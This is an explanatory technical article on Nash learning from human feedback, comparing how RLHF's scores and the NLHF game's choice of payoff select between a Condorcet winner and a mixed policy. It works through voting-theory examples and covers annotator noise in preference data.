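# Nash learning from human feedback: how the choice of payoff decides between one majority answer and a mixture

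## What game does Nash learning from human feedback play?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model on human judgments. RLHF condenses the judgments into one score per answer and trains the model to earn high scores. NLHF keeps the judgments as comparisons between two answers and treats training as a game between two players who each try to produce the answer that people like better. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

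People disagree about the best answer to many prompts, and the equilibrium then determines which answers the trained model gives and how often. It may be a single answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, or a mixture of several answers. Which of these occurs depends on people's preferences and on the game's payoff, a rule the designer chooses that sets how many points a player earns when, say, 60 percent of people prefer that player's answer.

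### From comparisons to a matrix

A developer shows an annotator a prompt and two responses, and the annotator marks the better one. Some annotators rank a longer list instead, and developers often convert these rankings into pairs, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). For a fixed prompt, the pairwise preference P(y ≻ y') is the fraction of people who prefer response y to response y'. If 70 percent of people prefer y, then P(y ≻ y') = 0.7 and P(y' ≻ y) = 0.3. When a response is compared with itself, P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

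With n responses, these numbers form an n-by-n table called the preference matrix P. Each entry and its mirror image across the diagonal add up to 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states this as P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones.

Nobody can ask the whole population about every pair of responses, so NLHF trains a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the pairwise preference. Munos and colleagues train it to predict which response an annotator picked. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is exactly the fraction of people who prefer one response over the other. The theory of the game mostly assumes this ideal case and treats the matrix as known.

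A small example shows what such a matrix can contain. Suppose that a prompt asks for a film to watch tonight, and that the model can recommend a comedy (y₁), a thriller (y₂) or a documentary (y₃). One third of people rank them y₁, y₂, y₃. Another third rank them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the last third y₃, y₁, y₂. The comedy is above the thriller in two of the three rankings, so P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 2/3. Counting the other pairs in the same way gives the full matrix:

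| P(y ≻ y') | y' = y₁ | y' = y₂ | y' = y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y = y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y = y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose people fall into three equal groups, each with its own consistent ranking of three films. Two thirds of people prefer the comedy to the thriller, two thirds prefer the thriller to the documentary, and two thirds prefer the documentary to the comedy. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) introduces the paradox with the same three groups.

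### Two policies and an equilibrium

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response to a prompt. To compare a policy π with a policy π', draw one response from each and ask a random person which is better. The chance that the person picks the response from π is

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Munos and colleagues define the goal of training as

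max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The inner minimization finds, for each policy π, the opponent π' against which π does worst. The outer maximization picks the policy whose worst result is best. The first player earns P(π ≻ π') and the second earns 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so their payoffs add up to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes them add up to 0 without changing either player's best choice, so NLHF is a zero-sum game.

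The full objective averages over many prompts. If the policy can choose its probabilities separately for each prompt, solving the game one prompt at a time gives the same result. In practice, training also adds a penalty, the KL term, that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar game of this kind. Let a win count 1, a loss 0 and a draw 1/2. A player who always shows rock follows a pure strategy, and loses every round to an opponent who notices and shows paper. Always showing paper or always showing scissors is just as easy to exploit. A player who shows each of the three with probability 1/3 follows a mixed strategy, and scores 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can do better by changing, so their pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite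 zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

In NLHF, the Nash solution is the first player's policy at an equilibrium, and it is the policy the trained model would have. It is pure if it always gives the same response, and mixed if it gives at least two with positive probability. Its guaranteed score is 1/2. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent could copy it, and any policy scores 1/2 against itself. Because both players face the same matrix, the minimax theorem ensures that some policy guarantees 1/2. A Nash solution is therefore a policy that no other policy beats on average. A candidate only needs to be checked against each single response, since its score against a mixture is an average of those scores.

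This test solves the film example. Let the policy recommend the three films with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Against an opponent who always recommends the comedy, it scores

p₁/2 + p₂/3 + 2p₃/3 = 1/2 + (p₃ − p₂)/6,

where the second form uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The score reaches 1/2 only if p₃ is at least as large as p₂. The same calculation against the thriller requires p₁ ≥ p₃, and against the documentary it requires p₂ ≥ p₁. So p₃ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₁ ≥ p₃, and all three probabilities must equal 1/3. The model would recommend each film a third of the time, and no other policy is a solution. If the three majorities differ in size, the probabilities can differ too, but Liu and colleagues note that the solution for three responses in a circle is always unique and always uses all three.

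A different population can produce the same matrix as the film example, apart from the numbering of the responses. Munos and colleagues describe three equally large types of people, each with a firm preference about only one pair of responses and none about the other two. In every pair, one third of people firmly favour one side and the rest split evenly, which again gives a majority of 2/3. The equilibrium again gives each response probability 1/3. The game depends on people's opinions only through the matrix, so a population with firm rankings and a mostly indifferent one can end up with the same policy.

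### Changing the payoff

Nothing in this construction forces the designer to pay the first player the raw fraction P(y ≻ y'). Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, observe that the original work did not demonstrate an advantage of doing so, and study a more general game:

max over π of min over π' of the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')),

with y drawn from π and y' from π'. The payoff function Ψ turns a pairwise preference into the number that the first player receives. The second player receives the same number with a minus sign, so the game is still zero-sum. The raw payoff is Ψ(t) = t. Adding a constant to Ψ leaves the solutions unchanged, and what counts is how much a win adds, and a loss subtracts, compared with a tie. The following table works this out for a majority of 2/3.

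| Payoff Ψ(t) | Gain from a win at 2/3 | Cost of a loss at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw: t | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Log-odds: log(t/(1−t)) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Step: 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie, 0 for a loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square: t² | 0.194 | 0.139 |

The log-odds payoff connects the game to RLHF. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which each response has a score r(y) and pairwise preferences follow from score differences through the logistic function. If this assumption holds, the log-odds of P(y ≻ y') equal r(y) − r(y'). The opponent's response then only subtracts an amount that the first player cannot influence, so the best policy maximises the expected score, as RLHF does. The step payoff depends only on which response the majority prefers, not on the size of the majority, and it turns the film example into rock-paper-scissors.

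The raw, log-odds and step payoffs are balanced, meaning that a win by some margin raises the payoff above its value at a tie by exactly as much as a loss by that margin lowers it: Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. The square payoff is not balanced, since a win probability of 2/3 raises it by more than a win probability of 1/3 lowers it. This makes the game asymmetric, and the two players may need different strategies at equilibrium, so Shi and colleagues look only at the first player's policy.

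Payoffs other than the raw one also matter in practice, because a trained preference model only approximates the true preferences. Suppose that 2/3 of people prefer y to y' and the model outputs 0.8. Training a policy on that output in effect uses a payoff with Ψ(2/3) = 0.8, even if the designer intended to use the raw payoff. The designer can therefore also use a theorem about general payoffs to determine which errors of the preference model are harmless. The analogy is limited because a fixed function Ψ gives the same output for any two pairs with the same true preference, while a model's errors can differ from pair to pair. Shi and colleagues allow Ψ to be random to represent such noise.

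The idea of passing preferences through a general function comes from earlier work by Azar and colleagues on training methods that do not use a game. They required that the function never decrease, but Shi and colleagues drop this condition.

### Winners, cycles and ordered groups

Judging a payoff requires a standard for what the game should return. The standards in this literature come from voting theory, and they use only which response in each pair the majority prefers. A response y beats y' if P(y ≻ y') is greater than 1/2.

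A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response one-on-one. There can be at most one, because two winners would have to beat each other. A payoff is Condorcet consistent if, whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the Nash solution is that winner alone.

The three films form a majority cycle, a loop of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. None of the films is a Condorcet winner, and if a model always recommended the same one, two thirds of people would prefer the film that beats it.

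The Smith set covers both situations. It is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the film example, it contains all three films. If the model can also recommend a musical that loses to each of them by majority, the Smith set stays the same. If it can also recommend a classic that beats every other film, the Smith set shrinks to the classic, even though the comedy, the thriller and the documentary still form a cycle. A payoff is Smith consistent if no Nash solution ever gives probability to a response outside the Smith set. This condition is stronger than Condorcet consistency and implies it.

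The five films fall into three layers: the classic, then the cycle of three, then the musical. Liu and colleagues prove that every set of responses has such a structure, provided that no two responses tie. The responses divide into groups S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ with two properties:

- each group is either a single response or a majority cycle that runs through all its members;
- every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later group.

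This division is unique, and S₁ is the Smith set. A group cannot have exactly two members, because a cycle needs at least three.

The proof builds the groups directly. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others, so it forms its own group and the proof continues with the rest. If there is a cycle, the proof enlarges it by inserting further responses for as long as the result is still a cycle. Any response left outside must then beat every member of the cycle or lose to every member. Otherwise, somewhere along the cycle, a member that beats the outside response would come just before a member that loses to it, and the response could be inserted between them. The remaining responses therefore split into those that beat the whole cycle and those that lose to it, and the same procedure applies to each part.

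No set smaller than S₁ could be the Smith set. Suppose some but not all members of a top cycle beat every response outside their group. Each response in the cycle beats the next, so somewhere in the cycle a response outside the group must beat one inside it, which contradicts the assumption.

These results assume that there are no ties, meaning that P(y ≻ y') is never exactly 1/2 for two different responses. Liu and colleagues argue that ties cannot occur when the number of annotators is odd, and that a more precise comparison can break a tie when one does occur. The first argument depends on every annotator having a strict ranking of all the responses. This is least plausible for paraphrases, which language models produce in great numbers, because most people have no real preference between them. An odd number of annotators still yields a majority for one paraphrase, but one person's arbitrary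 choice may decide it. Exact ties can also make the solution non-unique. If there are only two responses and they tie, every mixture of them is an equilibrium.

### Where the idea comes from

The game comes from the study of elections and is much older than language models. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces it to Germain Kreweras, who considered it in 1965, and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. The payoff is the majority margin, the share of voters who prefer one candidate minus the share who prefer the other. The equilibrium, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, gives the probabilities for drawing the winner by lot. Fishburn already allowed the payoff to be any odd function of the margin, meaning a function f with f(−m) = −f(m), which is the balanced payoff in another notation.

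In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues arrived at the same solution from machine learning. In a dueling-bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks two options, such as two rankings of search results, and observes only which one the user prefers. They named the equilibrium a von Neumann winner and extended it to policies that choose according to context, much as a language model responds to a prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with first making this equilibrium the goal of reinforcement learning from human preferences, before Munos and colleagues adopted it and added a KL term. Halpern and colleagues point out that the NLHF solution for a single prompt with finitely many responses and no KL term is a maximal lottery. Theorems about maximal lotteries therefore apply to it.

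## Why not give each response a single score?

RLHF avoids the game by working with scores, in two steps. The developer first fits the BTL model, P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), to the comparisons by looking for the scores r that make the recorded choices most probable. Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, so equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means 73 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring response.

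In the second step, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

average of r(y) under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). If τ is small, small differences in score have large effects. With τ = 0.1, a lead of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. As τ approaches zero, the response with the highest score takes all the probability.

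### Scores cannot represent a cycle

Liu and colleagues ask when a score can agree with the majority on every pair, so that r(y) > r(y') whenever most people prefer y to y'. The score r(y) can be higher by any amount, and they do not assume the logistic function, so their result applies to every way of scoring responses. If there are no ties, such a score exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

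Scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. In the film example, the comedy would have to score higher than the thriller, the thriller higher than the documentary, and the documentary higher than the comedy, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises in longer cycles.

Conversely, if there are no cycles, we can find scores that respect every majority. We first build a line in which each response beats the next. We start with any two responses, the winner in front, and insert each further response just before the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every response in front of the new one beats it, so each response in the line still beats the next. If a response in the finished line beat one ahead of it, that win and the stretch of the line between them would form a cycle. Since there are no cycles, each response beats everything behind it, so the scores n,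 n − 1, …, 1 from front to back respect every majority.

It is enough to look for cycles of three, because if there is any cycle, there is one of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members, where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on until yᵣ beats y₁. If yᵣ also beat y₂, leaving out y₁ would give a shorter cycle. So y₂ beats yᵣ, and y₁, y₂ and yᵣ form a cycle of three, which contradicts the assumption. Such cycles become very likely as the number of responses grows, at least under common models of how opinions vary.

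RLHF still produces scores when there is a cycle. If annotators compare each pair of films equally often, the best fit gives all three films equal scores. The KL term alone then determines the result, so the trained model recommends each film as often as the reference model did. The outcome also depends on which pairs the dataset contains, a weakness that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates with a three-way cycle. If annotators compare the comedy with the thriller and the thriller with the documentary, but never the documentary with the comedy, the fit puts the comedy first and the documentary last, although two thirds of people prefer the documentary to the comedy.

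### The fitted score follows the Borda count

When there is no cycle, a score that respects every majority exists, but RLHF may fit a different one. The fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score, the average chance of beating a random rival:

Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ z) over rivals z.

The rivals come from the same distribution as the responses that the developer sends out for comparison. Halpern and colleagues give a proof for the ideal case of unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot improve the fit, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Working this out gives

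average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y ≻ z) over z.

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's true average win rate, the Borda score. The fit therefore gets every response's average right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. If f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z, then Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Since σ is increasing, f is too, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

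Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved its link to the Borda count for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The proof requires the best-fitting scores to be finite. They are not finite if, for example, one response wins every comparison unanimously, because raising its score then always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) confirms that responses are still ranked by average win rate when the penalty is added.

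### Five labelers and three responses

If the BTL model is correct, the Borda count does no harm, because the response with the highest score is also the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues use an example with five labelers to show what can happen when the model is incorrect. Two rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂.

Three of the five labelers prefer y₃ to each alternative, so y₃ is the Condorcet winner. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and scores of 3 for y₃, 2 for y₁ and 1 for y₂ would respect all of them. But y₁ has the highest Borda score. A response earns one Borda point for each rival that each labeler ranks below it, so y₁ gets 7 points, y₃ gets 6 and y₂ gets 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the same example with colours in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

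If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for y₁, 0 for y₃ and −1.24 for y₂. These scores imply the following preferences:

| Comparison | True share | Share under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 100% | 82% |
| y₁ over y₃ | 40% | 58% |
| y₂ over y₃ | 40% | 22% |

y₃ beats y₁ by 3 to 2, but the fit gives y₁ the higher score, so with a small τ the trained model almost always answers y₁. This happens because y₂ loses to y₁ unanimously but to y₃ only by 3 to 2. If q is the share of y₂ among the responses that the developer samples for comparison, the Borda lead of y₁ over y₃ is 0.5q − 0.1. RLHF therefore chooses y₁ if y₂ makes up more than a fifth of the sample and y₃ if it makes up less. A model that produces many paraphrases of y₂ can change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes.

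Choosing y₁ can still be defended, since no labeler ranks it last, while two rank y₃ last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority supports, and they note the common complaint that it rewards blandness. A developer might want such a compromise, but it is harder to defend one that depends on how often the model happened to generate a third response that nobody ranks first.

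Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three supporters of y₃ claim to rank y₁ last, the totals become 6 for y₃, 5 for y₂ and 4 for y₁, so their favourite wins.

### A defence of RLHF

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, accept the Borda result and attribute RLHF's good performance in spite of it to how developers collect labels. A second labeler for each comparison would double the cost, so each pair usually gets only one. The recorded share of labelers who prefer a given response in a pair is then 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate is the fraction of its contests that it wins. Ranking by contests won is called Copeland's rule. Among n responses, a Condorcet winner wins n − 1 contests and every other response wins at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner gets the highest score.

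The argument also works with several labelers per pair if the developer records only the majority verdict. Xiao and colleagues call this Copeland RLHF. In the five-labeler example, y₃ wins two contests, y₁ wins one and y₂ wins none, so RLHF selects y₃. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce labels to majority votes because they regard the disagreement as noise.

The proof sets a derivative to zero, which assumes finite scores, but a response that wins every contest has no finite best score. The penalty on large scores fixes this gap in the proof, since the ranking by average win rate still holds with the penalty.

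The case for RLHF is much stronger with majority labels than with single labels. With one label per pair, the theorem guarantees only that RLHF finds the winner in the dataset, which may differ from the winner in the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen labeler judges each pair in the five-labeler example. Then y₁ always beats y₂, and y₃ wins each of its two contests with probability 0.6. The winner in the dataset is y₃ 36 percent of the time and y₁ 40 percent of the time, and the remaining 24 percent of the time the dataset contains a cycle. RLHF would therefore pick y₁, the wrong response, slightly more often than y₃, the right one.

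A real reward model also shares its parameters across prompts. To the extent that it pools single labels from many similar prompts, it learns roughly what share of the population prefers each response in a pair, and so it again ranks responses by Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success on these tests "largely incidental", a by-product of the limit on labeling costs. They recommend majority labels if developers start to collect several judgments per pair, and say the main drawback is the need for more labelers and data.

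Sharing parameters causes a second problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. For the BTL fit and a wide family of similar methods, it constructs cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted score ranks the other higher. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, so the fit may get a unanimous pair wrong in order to do better on the rest. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes adding a separate correction to each response's score and requiring the preferred response in the relevant pairs to lead by a minimum margin. Any scores that meet these constraints put a Condorcet winner first. The guarantee covers only responses that people have compared, while a reward model must also score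 new ones. NLHF can make such errors too, since its preference model is also a neural network.

Others defend RLHF by a different standard, the model's average usefulness to its users. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares RLHF with the most useful model possible. If the responses in the training data have the same distribution as the outputs of the model before RLHF, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as this best model. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the difference is extreme. Halpern and colleagues report a less favourable result from Gölz and colleagues, who consider the worst case over both users' preferences and the choice of comparison data. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response that is more useful to them. For large η, and without a KL term, the best possible average usefulness can be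 about η times that of RLHF, or more. For NLHF the factor is at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller one.

### What the game adds

When a Condorcet winner exists, RLHF trained on good majority labels already finds it, so the game adds little. The game can still use the shares of labelers who prefer each response directly, without converting them to majority labels. In the five-labeler example, a policy that always answers y₃ scores 0.6 against both y₁ and y₂, so no opponent beats it. The proportion q of y₂ in the dataset does not affect this result, provided that the preference model has learned the three comparisons correctly.

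The difference is clearer if we add an identical copy of the thriller to the film example and count a tie as half a win. Under majority labels, the comedy now wins 2 contests, each copy of the thriller wins 1.5, and the documentary wins 1. The scores were equal before, but now both RLHF and the Borda count recommend the comedy. In the game, the two copies can only share the thriller's one-third probability, and the other films keep theirs. This holds for exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the equilibrium, however similar they are.

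A single score is least useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the three groups in the film example make up 34, 33 and 33 percent of people instead of exact thirds. The comedy now has a slightly higher Borda score than the other films, so RLHF with a small τ recommends it almost every time, although 66 percent of people prefer the documentary. Majority labels do not help, because each film wins one contest, so the scores are equal and RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged. In the game with the raw payoff, the equilibrium policy recommends the comedy 34 percent of the time, the thriller 32 percent and the documentary 34 percent, and no other policy beats this mixture on average.

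The two methods still differ when the KL term is included. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* examines both with such a term and finds that the term improves the game's solution by the standards of voting theory, while the Borda count still fails some of the main standards.

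## Which payoffs always return the Condorcet winner?

With the raw payoff, the game returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the game has a pure equilibrium if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, and that this equilibrium is then the only one. Duersch and colleagues had characterised pure equilibria in symmetric zero-sum games in 2012, and the uniqueness is what Liu and colleagues add. The majorities can be very small, as in their example with four responses:

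| P(y ≻ y') | y' = y₁ | y' = y₂ | y' = y₃ | y' = y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y = y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y = y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y = y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent. Although y₃ beats y₁ with 54 percent, the largest majority in the table, the trained model would still answer y₄ every time.

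Shi and colleagues determine which other payoffs have this property. They prove that the game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

To always return the Condorcet winner, a payoff Ψ must score every win at least as high as a tie and every loss lower than a tie. The condition doesn't restrict how wins compare with each other, or how losses do, so Ψ need not be increasing. For example, a payoff that gives 3 points for a win with less than 60 percent, 1 for a larger win, 0 for a tie and −1 for any loss still always returns the Condorcet winner, even though it rewards narrow wins more than larger ones.

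### Why the condition is enough

Let y₁ be the Condorcet winner. Let π₁ and π₂ be the first and second players' policies at any equilibrium, and let V be the first player's average payoff there. Neither player can gain by switching to y₁, which bounds V both above and below.

If the first player switched to y₁, the payoff would be an average of the entries in y₁'s row of the payoff matrix. Each entry is the payoff for a win or a tie, so the average is at least Ψ(1/2). The switch cannot raise the payoff above V, so V ≥ Ψ(1/2).

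If the second player switched to y₁, the first player would receive an average of the entries in y₁'s column, weighted by π₁. The entry for y₁ against itself is Ψ(1/2), and every other entry is a loss and strictly lower. The switch cannot push the payoff below V, so V is at most this average. Together:

Ψ(1/2) ≤ payoff of y₁ against π₂ ≤ V ≤ payoff of π₁ against y₁ ≤ Ψ(1/2).

If π₁ gave any probability to a response other than y₁, the last inequality would be strict, and Ψ(1/2) would be smaller than itself. So π₁ always returns y₁.

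The proof also shows why only losses need a strict inequality. The value of the first player's policy is its worst-case payoff, and the first player never wins against an opponent who always answers y₁. Other policies are therefore worse than always answering y₁ only if losing to y₁ has a strictly lower payoff than a tie. The payoff for a win only has to be at least that of a tie, so that y₁ itself never does worse than a tie.

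### Why the condition is necessary

For this half, two responses are enough. Let a fraction t > 1/2 of people prefer y₁ to y₂. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent gives y₁ | Opponent gives y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives y₁ | Ψ(1/2) | Ψ(t) |
| First player gives y₂ | Ψ(1−t) | Ψ(1/2) |

Condorcet consistency demands that always giving y₁ is the only Nash solution. There are three cases.

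**Suppose a win has a lower payoff than a tie.** If the first player always gives y₁, the opponent's best reply is y₂, which leaves the first player with Ψ(t). The first player would then do better by switching to y₂, which produces a tie. So y₁ is not a solution, and this case cannot occur.

**If a win has a higher payoff than a tie**, the opponent's best reply to y₁ is y₁ itself, and the first player receives Ψ(1/2). If a loss had a higher payoff than a tie, the first player would switch to y₂. If a loss and a tie had equal payoffs, y₂ would guarantee Ψ(1/2) just as y₁ does, and the solution would not be unique. A loss must therefore have a lower payoff than a tie.

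**If a win has the same payoff as a tie,** always giving y₁ guarantees exactly Ψ(1/2). If a loss had the same payoff as a tie or a higher one, always giving y₂ would also guarantee Ψ(1/2), so a loss must again have a lower payoff.

Since t can be any number above 1/2, the three cases together give the theorem's condition.

### Four payoffs that pass and one that fails

The next table shows five payoffs for a game with two responses, where 55 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂. The loss-only payoff is Ψ(t) = min(t, 1/2), which stops increasing once half of people prefer the first player's response. The threshold payoff is 1 if at least 60 percent prefer the first player's response, and 0 otherwise.

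| Payoff | Win at 0.55 | Tie | Loss at 0.45 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | always y₁ |
| Log-odds | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | always y₁ |
| Step | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | always y₁ |
| Loss-only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | always y₁ |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any policy |

The raw payoff always returns the Condorcet winner because it is strictly increasing. The log-odds payoff is also strictly increasing, but it is infinite when a preference is unanimous, so a designer has to cap it before the theorem applies. With the cap, the game returns y₃ in the five-labeler example, where RLHF can pick y₁.

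The step payoff jumps at 1/2, but the theorem still applies because it does not require Ψ to be continuous. This payoff has a long history in voting theory. Brandl and colleagues note that several authors replaced each majority margin with its sign before computing a maximal lottery.

Under the loss-only payoff, every entry in a Condorcet winner's row is 1/2, so the second player has no reason to choose one response over another. The first player's only solution is still to always choose the winner, because every other policy risks losing to it. The payoff is not balanced, and when there is no Condorcet winner, it can lead the model to settle on a single response even though a majority prefers another.

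The threshold payoff does not always return the Condorcet winner. A designer might choose it to ignore majorities that could be due to chance, but in the example it sets all four entries of the matrix to 0. Every policy is then a Nash solution, including the one that always gives y₂, the response that most people like less. The same happens even if 70 percent prefer y₁. A win then has a payoff of 1, but a loss and a tie both have a payoff of 0. Every policy therefore gets 0 against an opponent that always gives y₁, so every policy is again a solution.

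A small change fixes this payoff so that it always returns the Condorcet winner. The revised payoff is 1 for a win with at least 60 percent, 1/2 for a tie or a smaller win, and 0 for any loss. A payoff with this property can score narrow wins the same as ties, but it must score even narrow losses lower.

### What the preference model has to get right

Shi and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that the game is robust to some errors in the preference model. The game still returns the Condorcet winner if, whenever y beats y', the model outputs at least 1/2 for y against y' and less than 1/2 for y' against y, and if it outputs exactly 1/2 for every response against itself.

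This holds even if the errors differ from pair to pair, because the squeeze only uses whether each entry is above or below the value of a tie. The proof also uses only the winner's row and column. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, and only the 99 that include the winner matter. In the example with four responses, the preference model could output 0.9 for each of y₄'s three wins and reverse every majority among y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the game would still return y₄. But a developer does not know in advance which response is the winner, so in practice the model has to be reliable on all pairs.

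The requirement about identical responses affects the equilibrium. Suppose 55 percent prefer y₁ to y₂, and the preference model outputs exactly 0.55 and 0.45 for this pair but scores each response against itself at 0.4. Always giving y₁ guarantees only 0.4, since the opponent can copy it. At equilibrium the first player gives y₁ with probability 1/4 and y₂, the less popular response, with probability 3/4. The developer can prevent this by fixing the score of identical responses at 1/2. If the model's outputs for two different responses depend on the order in which they are presented, the problem is harder to correct.

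### How hard near-even pairs are

Errors in the size of predicted win probabilities are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined reward models on pairs that several annotators had judged. Skywork-Reward, a large open model, gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.84 when the annotators agreed on a preference, and 0.76 when most of them called the pair a tie. Such overconfidence does not affect the Condorcet winner as long as the model scores the right response higher, but it makes a high win probability weak evidence that the model has done so on a close pair.

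If a preference model gets the majority wrong on a single pair, the equilibrium can change a lot. Suppose that in the example with four responses, the model outputs 0.49 instead of 0.51 for y₄ against y₃ and is correct on every other pair. The model's matrix then has no Condorcet winner. With the raw payoff, the equilibrium gives y₂ 25 percent of the time, y₃ 50 percent, and y₄, the true winner, 25 percent instead of 100.

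Ruling out errors of this size takes a lot of data. In a dueling-bandit problem, the number of comparisons needed to establish a majority grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance of the pairwise preference from 1/2. For a majority of 60 percent, about 65 independent judgments give a 95 percent chance that the sample favours the right response. For a majority of 51 percent, the same chance requires about 6,800 judgments. A preference model can pool evidence from similar prompts and responses, but this helps only as far as people's preferences on them are also similar.

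Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, show that finding a Condorcet winner can take far fewer comparisons if one is known to exist. If a response almost ties with the winner, a program can then eliminate that response by finding a third one that clearly beats it. NLHF cannot rely on this method because its equilibrium depends on the winner's own comparisons, and because a developer usually does not know whether a prompt has a Condorcet winner.

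Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues find such disagreement in 39 percent of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, even after excluding pairs where all the annotators saw a tie or only a slight difference. Each pair has only three to five annotators, so disagreement among them does not imply a near-even split in the population, but their labels are often too few to establish which response the majority prefers.

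Whether a preference probability is above or below 1/2 can also depend on whom the developer asks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two experts and the two crowdworkers who judged each pair in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each group had only two people. But Jha regards the figure as a lower bound, because unanimous pairs are easier than the rest and the two experts disagree with each other on half of all pairs. Using language models as judges instead of people adds another source of error. The three that Jha tested reversed their verdict on 24 to 45 percent of items when Jha swapped the order of the two responses.

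People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68 percent of the time. As a rough model, suppose each person has a fixed preference but reports the opposite with probability ε, independently each time. The two reports agree with probability (1−ε)² + ε², which equals 0.68 if ε = 0.2. These errors never move a majority to the other side of 1/2, but they shrink every margin to 60 percent of its size. A true majority of 55 percent then looks like 53 percent and takes almost three times as many judgments to detect.

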